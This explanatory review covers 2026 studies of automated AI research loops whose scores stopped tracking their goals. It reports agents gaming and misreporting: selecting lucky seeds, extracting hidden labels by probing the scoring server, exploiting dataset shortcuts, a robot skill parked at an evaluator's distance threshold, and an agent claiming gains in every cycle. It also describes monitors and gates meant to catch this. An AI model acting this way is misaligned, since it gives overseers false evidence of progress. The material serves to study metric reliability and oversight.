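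Judges often favour longer answers, and repeated training can magnify the preference. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that without a length penalty, responses grew to about three times the length of GPT-4's by the third round. The share of comparisons they won rose quickly, but fell to 12 percent after correction for length. The grader was a separate model, so the drift can occur without self-grading. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a length control and also trains the model to judge, which brought its verdicts closer to those of GPT-4 and people.

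Inflating every score by the same amount does little harm in systems that train on comparisons, because the better answer still ranks higher. Inflation causes problems when it favours some answers over others, or when the system accepts any answer above a fixed score.

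## Two automated research runs whose score stopped tracking the goal

Majority-vote training follows a recipe that people wrote, whereas in automated research language models write the recipes. Anthropic ran such a project on an AI safety problem and published the results in April 2026. A team at Amazon entered another in a public contest and described it in June. Both loops produced scores that overstated what they had achieved. People discovered this in one case, and an agent inside the loop discovered it in the other.

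### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic's agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, its teacher. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves in the future. A strong model that copies its teacher exactly also copies the teacher's mistakes. But if the strong model is already more capable than its teacher and needs only a rough indication of the task, it can end up more accurate than the labels it trained on.

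Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The student is the strong model after training with the weak teacher's help, and the ceiling is the same model after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 75 percent. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Dividing by the gap magnifies small differences, so in this example a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes its PGR by 0.05.

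The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student predicted which of two chatbot answers was better. In two other tasks, it judged whether a mathematics solution or a piece of code was correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that was harder or came from different sources.

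### Nine agents and 800 hours

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, about 800 hours across all the agents, and reached 0.97. Their work cost roughly $18,000.

Each agent had an isolated workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The researchers had removed the labels from the workspaces. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The system had no separate gate, so the agents decided which ideas to keep and develop.

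The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human result. A fixed workflow also made them less effective, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had done a quick check of the idea.

One of the simple methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. A more elaborate method scored 0.78 by estimating when the teacher was likely to be wrong. It measured the untrained student's preference between the two answers, using several prompt wordings and both answer orders. It combined these preferences with the teacher's labels, trained the student on the corrected labels, then repeated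 the correction using the trained student's predictions.

To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of them to the mathematics and coding tasks, retuning only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

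The mathematics result is good evidence that the best method had learned more than the answers to the chat test, since those answers would not have helped on a different task. However, all these tests used the same two Qwen models, so the method could depend on something specific to them.

### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and leaked labels

The researchers had kept mathematics and code out of the main search because agents found ways to score well on them without using the teacher. On mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On code, they found that some models' solutions were more likely to be right than others', and learned to recognise which solutions came from the same model. They also wrote tests and ran the programs to see whether they worked.

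Picking the most common answer is a legitimate method in majority-vote training. It was a hack here because the researchers wanted to find out how to learn from a weak teacher, and an agent that picks the most common answer doesn't need a teacher. The student's predictions did become more accurate, but the score didn't show whether that accuracy came from weak supervision or from somewhere else.

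Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on data from other sources, so those tests didn't expose the shortcuts either. This makes sense because the most common answer to a competition problem is often right whichever competition it comes from. The stock phrases that earned high scores from Wahi's judge could also score well on held-out tests for the same reason.

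Agents also exploited the scoring server. Training involves random choices, controlled by a number called the seed, so the same method produces slightly better or worse models from run to run. Agents trained with many seeds and kept the model with the best score. In an extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also learned some of the hidden labels by slightly changing their predictions and checking how the score changed, concentrating on the few examples they were least certain about.

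The researchers found that limiting the number of submissions prevented the hacks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. A limit doesn't control what an agent uses its scores to find out, and an agent that knows where it is uncertain may need only a few submissions. Other hacks, such as running the code, need none. A limit of ten might also prevent much of the honest research, since the agents would get little feedback on their ideas.

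*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the reported 0.97 should not come from a known hack. It may still be somewhat too high. The agents had unlimited access to the scores, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had essentially become a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. A high score on such data partly reflects the selection of methods that happened to do well on it. The researchers had also failed to predict any of the hacks, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to patch the environment, so it would be hard to rule out a hack that nobody noticed.

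### Half a point on a production model

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which chat answers people find helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ about which method this was. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes it as the winning one. The technical post by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the label-correction method that had scored 0.78. If the technical post is right, the trial did not directly test the method that scored 0.97. The half point is also not a PGR, which depends on the size of the gap, since half a point is a quarter of a two-point gap but only a fortieth of a twenty-point gap.

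One explanation is that the method was overfitted to the small models and their data. It can correct a teacher's label only if the untrained student has a clear preference. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The method that made results worse on code similarly depended on the student's initial judgement. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets used to find them.

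They suspect, however, that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge, because they asked it only to choose between A and B in a single token. It might have shown clearer preferences if it had reasoned before choosing, or if they had compared the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. This is plausible, since a much larger model can presumably recognise helpful answers to some degree. It remains a guess until someone repeats the trial with better questions, which would be straightforward.

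The two explanations overlap. If a method works only on models that reveal their preferences in one token, it is overfitted in a sense, even if a better way of asking would fix it. The failure on code makes overfitting the more likely explanation, but a single trial of one method is weak evidence. Running the human-tuned methods on the same production data would help. If they also produced no gain, the trial itself would be a more likely cause than the agents' method.

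### A follow-up with several benchmarks

Two of the researchers took part in a later study that changed much of this design. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method had closed, a measure similar to PGR, and took the geometric mean across the benchmarks.

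The geometric mean multiplies n values and takes the nth root, so it penalises uneven results. Suppose one method closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, while another closes 50 percent on each. The uneven method has the higher ordinary average, 63 to 50, but the lower geometric mean, 43 to 50. A trick that works on one benchmark therefore raises the score little unless the others improve too.

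The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could no longer change one answer at a time to learn its label. A separate evaluator ran the tests, and one benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden from the agents. Before training, a monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

For all ten behaviours, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the researchers let the agents optimise a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the view that a narrow score contributed to the problem in the earlier study, although the tasks were different.

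Cheating became rare, and the researchers flagged only 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which is close to the earlier practice of picking the best seed. Only one flagged method, one of these resubmissions, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers also note that their best result for each behaviour is biased upwards even without cheating, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

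The follow-up had more success with a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the agent had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 solutions, so the 65 percent is also a score it selected for. The experiment doesn't establish why the weak-to-strong method failed on Sonnet 4.

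### A-Evolve-Training

Amazon's system improved a model for the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. Every team started with the same 30-billion-parameter language model and submitted a small set of additional weights for it. The model had to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it, for instance by decoding a cipher or working out what an unfamiliar operator in an equation does. During the contest, a public leaderboard showed each team's score on part of a hidden test.

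*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes a loop that ran for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. Each round used eight identical agents. One reran the baseline to measure the noise, while the other seven tried different changes to the training data or settings. Every agent started from the same original code, which the loop never overwrote. A successful change carried over only as an instruction in the search policy, a document listing what the next round's agents should try.

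At the end of each round, a collector agent read all the results, fetched the public leaderboard and wrote a report in a fixed format. A meta agent then revised the search policy. It worked under a set of rules, called the constitution, that it could read but not change. According to the constitution, the leaderboard score was authoritative, and the meta agent should use any gap between it and the internal score to judge how far to trust the internal one. If the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds, the agents had to explore a different kind of change.

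The internal score came from the team's own development tests. For the first two rounds, it rose in step with the leaderboard:

| Round | What the agents worked on | Internal score | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting recipe, written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining the early improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score, especially on equations | 0.93 | 0.85 |
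| 4 | Changes that should also work on the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the internal score had been stuck at about 0.65. They raised it to as high as 0.82, and the overall internal score of the best candidates reached 0.93 to 0.94. The leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

### Why better equation scores changed so little

Shi and colleagues conclude that the internal score had stopped being a reliable guide. Figures from another contestant suggest that the leaderboard barely moved because equation puzzles are a small part of the hidden test. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, lists nine types of puzzle and their shares of that test. Equations with visible digits make up 7.7 percent, or 16.3 percent when combined with the related puzzles in which symbols replace the digits.

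If accuracy on 7.7 percent of a test rises by 0.17, the total score rises by only 0.013, or by 0.028 with the larger share. So even a genuine improvement in equations could have produced little more than the small change on the leaderboard. The 0.09 rise in the internal score is harder to explain. Either equations counted for far more in the internal score than in the contest, or the internal score also rose on other puzzles in ways that did not carry over to the contest.

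These possibilities call for different repairs. If the internal tests contained too many equations, the team could correct the weights and keep using the score. If the agents had fitted the training data too closely to the internal tests, the team would need new test puzzles. The round 4 policy rebalanced the domains and reweighted the criterion for choosing among saved versions of the model, which suggests that the mix of puzzles was at least part of the problem. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that the loop's feedback comes from the same distribution as its objective.

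The gap was probably avoidable. Patel set aside 100 real training puzzles of each type, trained only on newly generated ones with different values, and found that scores on the set-aside puzzles closely predicted scores on the hidden test. This works because the organisers used the same programs to generate the training and test puzzles.

### Reversing the search

The meta agent did not have this breakdown of the test, but the loop ran a useful experiment by reducing the weight of equations in training. The internal score on equations fell, while the leaderboard score did not get worse. Other candidates had raised the internal score with no visible external gain. Together, these results suggested that equations were not limiting the model's performance.

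The meta agent then reversed the search policy and asked for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the leaderboard score. It told agents to rebalance overrepresented types of puzzle and to distrust any internal gain until an external check confirmed it. In round 4, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry at the time.

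Stopping work on equations made sense under either explanation of the gap. But the experiment could not show whether the equation gains were real, because a moderate loss on such a small part of the test would also have been hard to detect. It is also unclear how much the reversal helped. On a public test of 300 puzzles, about the size Patel describes, a difference of 0.01 is three puzzles. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, the organiser's review of the contest, warns that repeated submissions can differ by a few points.

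Shi and colleagues ran the whole campaign only once, with a single benchmark and a single base model. The team's project page, A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, states these limits openly.

### A leaderboard consulted every round

The leaderboard was better evidence than the internal score because it was a held-out test, with puzzles the agents could not see or train on. But it was not a *sealed* test, one whose result never influences which changes a loop keeps, because the loop fetched the results every round and used them to decide what to do next. By round 4, the leaderboard had influenced three revisions of the search policy, so the final score of 0.86 was no longer independent evidence of how good the model was.

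How much this inflated the score depends on how often the loop used the leaderboard scores and how closely it followed them. Four rounds allow far less overfitting than the unlimited scoring in Anthropic's study, so the effect may well have been small. Noise in a short public test was probably a bigger problem.

Other results from the contest show that small differences on the public leaderboard were unreliable. The organisers based the final ranking on a separate private score. Patel's submission with the best private score, 0.860, scored 0.844 on the public leaderboard. A model Patel used for comparison scored 0.856 in public but 0.832 in private, so choosing by public score would have picked the weaker of the two. One team in NVIDIA's review ranked second on the public leaderboard and sixth on the private one.

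*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) examines a contest with two tracks, planning and execution. In planning, private scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones, but the two rankings were fairly similar. In execution, public scores did not predict hidden performance, and the public leader's score fell from 72.7 to 45.5.

Amazon's headline comparison also predates the end of the contest. On 1 June 2026, its entry ranked eighth among roughly 4,000. In the final private ranking, according to Patel, the winner scored 0.92 and the median team scored 0.85. Private and public scores are not strictly comparable, but Amazon's public score of 0.86 looks less exceptional beside those figures than beside a leading score of 0.87. The result still shows that the loop could produce a competitive model without human help, but it is weak evidence that the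 loop had nearly matched the best that people could do.

### Who noticed, and how

People at Anthropic recognised the hacks and tried to block them, but the agents kept finding new ones. The researchers discovered the failed transfer only after the search, when they tried a method on another model. The agents received a single score, PGR, which a hack could raise just as a genuine discovery could, so they could not tell from the score that they had stopped working on the intended problem.

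At Amazon, the meta agent recognised the gap after the third of four rounds, in time to change the last one. It could do so because the internal score and the leaderboard had moved together and then separated, and because its constitution, written by people, put the leaderboard first. Shi and colleagues say that the loop "changed what counted as evidence", but the constitution had already set that priority. The loop itself tested whether equations mattered and rewrote its instructions accordingly. That is an achievement, though a narrower one than discovering without such a rule that a metric is misleading.

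The same rule limits which mistakes the loop can find. The meta agent can detect problems with the internal score by comparing it with the leaderboard, but it has no third score to check the leaderboard against, and the constitution forbids it from questioning the leaderboard. Patel describes a choice that would have exposed this weakness, a default guess that contestants discussed for some of the hardest puzzles. It raised the public score but lowered the private one. If Amazon's agents had found that guess, the rules would have required them to keep it.

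## A robot that passed its tests for 123 rounds and never did the task

Amazon's loop changed course when its internal score drifted away from the leaderboard. The loop described in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) also had a clear measure of its goal, but it kept accepting changes while that measure stayed at zero. In this loop, coding agents rewrote the software of a simulated robot for several weeks. The robot's main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter on the top shelf of the fridge, after moving anything already there to another shelf. None of its 486 completed attempts succeeded.

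### The loop and its tests

The robot is an arm on a mobile base in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. Its only inputs are its head and wrist cameras and its joint sensors. A task program calls skills, such as finding, approaching and grasping an object. Skills can call external models, for example one that outlines objects in an image. The fridge task takes about fifteen steps, and the program states what each step should achieve.

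Three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT models, maintained this software. The first wrote the task programs. The second, the proposer, analysed the failures, including camera images of them, and rewrote the skills. If it decided that code could not fix a problem, it could call the third, a research agent, to find and install a new model.

In most rounds, the robot attempted each task in four scenes. The evaluator, which could read the true state of the simulation, judged every step and gave a short diagnosis of each failure, such as "wrong region". The gate then tested the proposer's changes in the simulator. It replayed the recorded failure with the new code, then compared the old and new code on fresh scenes and on a held-out task. Wang later added recorded failures that the proposer could not see, and checks on other skills that a change might affect.

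People could repair only the harness, which here included the evaluator, the tests, the loop's memory and the description of the robot's motors. They were not allowed to write skills, task programs or the code that connects external models.

### From discovery to standstill

The first phase (rounds 1 to 36) went well. The condiments start outside the robot's view, which no prompt mentioned. At first the robot picked similar-looking objects it could see, and the proposer kept adjusting how it ranked them. People then corrected the evaluator to report that no camera could see the target. The proposer changed its approach and requested a model for choosing new viewpoints. It found a bug in the planner it received, requested a repair and built a skill for looking around. By round 16 the robot was searching for objects it could not see.

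The agent worked out for itself that the robot should search, although this depended on a person correcting the diagnosis. Wang reports that out-of-view failures then disappeared, but the same diagnosis appears again in the round-by-round record at round 37, when the fridge was still the only task.

In the second phase (rounds 37 to 102), the agents worked more on reaching and grasping, and Wang added two easier tasks, moving an item from the counter to a cabinet or to the sink. The sink task produced the only successes of the run, 14 in 230 attempts. An intermediate step had failed in nine of them. Typically, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall into the sink.

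By the end of this phase the loop had stalled. From round 90 to round 102, each fridge and cabinet scene ended the same way every time it was run. The simulator was deterministic and the loop reused the same scenes, so the proposer kept receiving failures it had already seen, some more than twenty times.

In the third phase (rounds 103 to 123), people repaired the loop's memory and tests, and the research agent installed many new models. In three of the four fridge scenes, the robot still failed every round at finding the top shelf, and in the fourth it failed at grasping.

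| Rounds | Completed attempts, all tasks | Successes (all at the sink) | Accepted skill changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–59 | 237 | 0 | 33 |
| 60–65 | 49 | 0 | 8 |
| 66–102 | 434 | 13 | 14 |
| 103–123 | 252 | 1 | 2 |

### Parking on the surface of a sphere

Wang argues that an accepted change helps only under three conditions. The evidence must show what actually caused the failure (*representability*), some change the proposer is allowed to make must fix it (*expressibility*), and the gate must distinguish better changes from worse ones (*resolvability*). Wang thinks software meets these conditions almost automatically. That seems too generous, given the inverted contract labels and broken parsers in the earlier cases, but all three conditions are certainly harder to meet with robots.

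The first condition failed when the robot had to get close enough to an object to grasp it. The evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the arm's base, but whether an arm can reach a point also depends on its joints and on what is in the way. The approach skill came to park the robot with the target almost exactly at that limit, and 276 recorded successes lie between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. When the robot then tried to grasp the target, its arm could not reach.

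This fits the definition of reward hacking that requires no intent, since the skill satisfied the evaluator without making a grasp possible. It also misdirected later repairs, because the loop attributed each failure to the step where it became visible, and a bad parking position could look like a faulty grasp. The description of the robot's motors left out the torso lift, which would have brought the top shelf within reach. The proposer reported missing information on the motors 34 times.

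*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports the importance of this condition. The study varied the feedback that coding agents received about simulated robots. On a task that involved hanging up a wrench, agents that saw only the outcome of a whole attempt kept repairing the final reach, although the robot had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring much earlier. Their programs succeeded 7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the feedback described the result of each skill. Average success over five tasks rose from 25 to 52 percent with this more detailed feedback, but success fell from 90 to 50 percent on a syringe-packing task, where the final scene already shows what went wrong. Detailed feedback therefore helps mainly when the cause lies well before the visible failure.

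### Thousands of lines to find a shelf

The top shelf is an example of how the second condition can fail. One of the robot's models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. Another accepted a full description but marked areas spanning several shelves. The proposer tried to identify the top shelf with geometric rules about edges, recesses and neighbouring surfaces. The skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and it called an object finder that had another 48.

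The loop had recorded this failure in two scenes. Over 27 attempts, the proposer's changes always fixed it in one scene and never in the other. A fix in round 36 passed all the tests and worked for a while, but the problem returned when the task programs and camera viewpoints changed.

A small vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, correctly identified the top shelf and the one below it in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The proposer was a much larger model of this kind and received images of the failures, so it could probably have identified the shelves too. But the proposer could influence the robot only through code and requests for models, and the robot never called it while working.

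Wang concludes that the agent could not switch to a different kind of model and that piling up rules was its best available move. Both claims are open to doubt, because the proposer could request new models. It filed 46 requests on this problem, but the harness tested them as if they were code and recorded them as failed attempts. The proposer later declined the problem 15 times because its notes showed that it had already made the request. Many of the requests, however, asked for improvements to the existing model, so delivering them might not have solved the problem.

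Chen, Zhu and colleagues observed a similar habit in a task where code would have been enough. To pack a syringe, a robot has to account for the syringe's length as it moves through a narrow opening. Agents without expert-written skills could have built a general model of possible collisions but never did. They added fixed clearances, safe heights and retries instead. Some of the 33 thresholds may therefore reflect how these agents write code as well as the limits on what they could change.

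Letting a large model control the robot directly would remove the restriction to code, but this approach is not yet reliable. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, working from camera images without special training, succeeded on average 22 percent of the time across 42 simulated tasks. The best of the five trained robot policies in the comparison reached 19 percent.

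### Tests that could not tell better from worse

The gate's replay test required a change to fix at least 60 percent of the recorded failures of a given kind, but there were usually only one or two recordings. A change that fixed one of two scored 50 percent and failed, so it never reached the fresh scenes, where it might have proved useful. The gate rejected 119 changes that had fixed at least one recorded failure.

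It also accepted changes on almost no evidence. Between rounds 40 and 65, 22 changes passed although the fresh-scene comparisons showed neither a win nor a loss. The proposer had seen the recordings that these changes fixed, so the changes could have fitted only those cases. Comparisons in which the old and new code produced different outcomes could also mislead. When the harness reran 36 of these, the difference disappeared in 16.

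Some tests never exercised the skill they were meant to test. In round 60, five of the six fresh trials of a new grasp failed before the robot tried to grasp anything. Because the old and new code failed at the same earlier step, the trials gave no information about the grasp. More trials like these would not have helped much.

The three conditions do not cover everything that went wrong. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot learning, adds two relevant requirements. The part of the system that receives a change must be able to use it, and the change must keep its value after later changes. The top-shelf fix from round 36 did not survive later changes. Between rounds 114 and 121, the research agent installed eleven new models, including several meant to identify the top shelf. They passed their own tests, but no skill ever called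 them.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A task with many steps in a row is much less reliable than any of its steps. Let pⱼ be the probability that step j succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability of completing a task with m steps is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

If each of fifteen steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, S = 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having worked.

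Now suppose a change raises the reliability of step j by Δpⱼ and leaves the other probabilities as they were. The task improves by

ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

Making one of the fifteen steps perfect raises that step's reliability by 0.1 but the whole task's by only about 0.023. If any other step has no chance of succeeding, the task's reliability doesn't rise at all, so a robot that never finds the top shelf will not complete the task more often even if its grasp really improves.

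The first bracket also determines how often the robot reaches step j. With fifteen steps at 0.9, only about 23 attempts in 100 reach the last one, so the loop collects little evidence about it. In the fridge task, 57 percent of the 224 attempts from round 66 onwards failed the first step, only six attempts passed the first four steps, and two passed the first five. Of the 57 changes the loop accepted during the run, 51 concerned perception, which comes first in every task. Wang calls this pattern *frontier lock*, in which the loop keeps working on the first unreliable step because it has hardly any failures from the later ones to learn from.

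The grasping change of round 118 is Wang's main example of a local gain that did not improve results over the whole chain. It won repeated comparisons on a fresh scene and on the held-out task, yet the next 60 attempts at the three tasks all failed. The formula explains the failures well in the three fridge scenes where the robot never found the shelf. But in the final round, five of the twelve attempts across all tasks reached the grasp and failed there. The new grasp was evidently still unreliable, and its wins in two situations were weak evidence that it had improved much.

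### A score that stayed at zero

In most of the earlier cases, the loop's main metric rose when it should not have. Here, the metric that mattered was accurate and visible to anyone. The counts of accepted changes and installed models rose, and a change needed only local evidence that it improved a step, even if the robot still did not complete the task.

Selecting on completed fridge tasks would not have fixed this. If every candidate scores zero, a gate that requires an improvement rejects them all, and one that accepts ties lets them all through. Selecting on completion would also have rewarded lucky drops on the sink task. Local tests were a reasonable response, but nothing in the loop checked whether a series of local gains brought the robot closer to completing the task. Wang suggests two changes that the run did not test. The first is to start some tests partway through a task, so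 that later steps get exercised, and the second is to count a new model as progress only once a working skill calls it.

Whole-task selection can work when the robot already succeeds some of the time. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, built a loop that rewrites the instructions of a model controlling a simulated arm. The loop tries each validation task three times each with the old and new instructions, and accepts the new ones only if the robot completes at least three more attempts with them and is no less safe. On 99 held-out attempts at unfamiliar kinds of task, the robot succeeded 18 to 42 more times with the instructions from five runs of the loop than with the original ones.

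Much of that gain came from finishing within a fixed budget of model requests, not from better knowledge of the robot's body, and it did not transfer to the one other model tested. The improved instructions also caused all seven collisions with the table in the held-out tests. One part of the gripper extends 12 millimetres below the point that the robot's tools report as its tip, so the model had no information about it, much as Wang's agents had none about the torso lift.

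*ENPIRE* (2026) describes a loop for physical robots that resets the scene, runs the policy and verifies the outcome each time. Wang reports that ENPIRE's agents reached near-perfect success on dexterous tasks, and sees this as evidence that a good harness matters more than a stronger agent.

### Two repairs for every accepted change

People made 113 numbered repairs to Wang's harness, about two for each of the 57 accepted skill changes. Most corrected what the agents were told, what the loop stored or what it rewarded. Others fixed the simulator or the replay system. The agents had identified several of these faults themselves when explaining why they declined to change a skill.

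Small changes in wording could have large effects. In rounds 93 and 94, after a warning that the gate rejected repairs specific to one scene, the proposer declined all eight problems it received. A new paragraph then explained that later attempts could build on rejected ones, and in round 96 eleven of the proposer's twelve attempts contained actual edits. The system was changing between these rounds, so the new paragraph may not explain the whole difference.

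Wang ran the loop once, in one kitchen layout, without a comparison run, and the tests, models and tasks all changed along the way. The records are still good evidence that particular faults occurred, since the parking distances and lost requests don't depend on a comparison. But they can't establish how much each fault contributed to the failure, or whether the fridge task would have succeeded without it.

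Another run might also have gone differently. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of two methods in which agents learn by keeping notes. They found that a self-improving loop can amplify noise in an agent's results, and that improvement depended heavily on task order. Wang began with the hardest task and added the easier ones only in rounds 60 and 66.

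Wang's claim that the agent was "rarely the bottleneck" is the hardest to support from a single run. In experiments by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, models with similar first attempts differed greatly in how well they used feedback. After two rounds, Claude Opus 5 at its higher effort setting had improved from 45 to 74 percent, while GPT-6 Astra had improved only from 43 to 48 percent. Wang switched the agents to GPT-6 Astra in round 76, initially at low reasoning effort. The loop accepted 51 skill changes in the 75 rounds before the switch and 6 in the 48 rounds after it. The change of model could explain that drop, although stricter tests and harder remaining problems could too.

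## Two experiments on whether a loop can notice its own failure

In most of the cases so far, a person had to notice that the score was misleading or that the loop had stalled. A loop that runs unattended for months would have to notice this itself. Two groups tested that ability in 2026. Park and Choi varied the information available to a loop's evaluator. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting tested whether programs that agents had written and improved would raise an alarm when they stopped working.

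### A website with simulated visitors

Park and Choi gave an agent a small website and asked it to get as many visitors as possible to sign up. The agent could edit the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing text. Code tests cannot show whether an edit increases sign-ups, because that depends on what visitors do.

A simulator supplied the visitors. In each cycle it measured four properties of the site: whether the landing page had a clear button to click, how large the page was, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was. It used a formula to turn these into a probability of signing up, then applied that probability to a fixed group of visitors. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so any change in sign-ups came from the agent's edits rather than chance.

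The agent and the simulator ran on separate, unconnected networks, so the agent could not read or alter the sign-up counts. To check this, the researchers put a secret string on the simulator's server. Before every run, they confirmed that the host computer could fetch the string and that the agent could not, even with the server's exact address. After every cycle, they searched the agent's files and output for the string and never found it.

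The experiment kept the agent and its task the same and varied only the gate and the feedback it gave. In one arrangement, the agent judged its own edits, and the gate accepted any that came with a reason why it would help. In another, a stronger model judged the edits. It read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts, but never saw the sign-ups. Its prompt told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned that decorative additions could make the page heavier and put visitors off. In the last arrangement, the gate accepted a change only if the simulator measured more sign-ups. Accepted changes went live, and the harness rolled back rejected ones.

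### Plausible changes that lost sign-ups

Each arrangement had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 30 of its changes (56 percent) brought no increase in sign-ups. The counts below are calculated from the rates Park and Choi report. The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, which started at about 33 sign-ups.

| Gate | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted without a gain | Improvements rejected, of 8 | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
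|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 18 | 10 | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 9 | 4 | 3 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because that gate accepts exactly the changes that raise sign-ups. Of the nine changes the judge accepted, four (44 percent) reduced sign-ups, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements (38 percent). Picking nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about one time in three, so the experiment gives little evidence that the judge could tell good changes from bad ones.

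One run under the agent's own verdict shows how the errors built up:

| Cycle | Change | Sign-ups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Remove two early steps from the sign-up process | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrite the landing page with a clear headline and button | 95 |
| 3 | Remove a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Add text about other customers above the button | 98 |
| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
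| 6 | Add a testimonial from a named customer | 91 |

The agent was right about the first three changes, which were obvious improvements. When it ran out of obvious improvements, it made changes based on standard marketing advice, which sounded just as convincing but lost 13 sign-ups.

The judge made similar mistakes. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites over possible broken links, although they brought 15 and 16 more sign-ups. The judge could work out page size or text length from the files, but it had no way to determine how much either mattered to visitors.

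An obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the formula, so a judge that relies on ordinary marketing knowledge is bound to fail wherever the formula departs from it. Park and Choi reply that real websites surprise experts too. In published experiments, by some reports, around two thirds of the ideas that experts thought good did not improve the metric or made it worse. This is fair evidence that a gap between expert judgement and results exists, but weak evidence of its size. Park and Choi acknowledge that the judge might have been wrong far less often with other weights in the formula.

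### When the judge can check the answer

The researchers also ran a control task in which the evaluator could check success directly on the website. Every evaluator received the same list of requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now made no mistakes, but the agent's own verdict was as uninformative as before, and half of the changes the agent approved achieved nothing.

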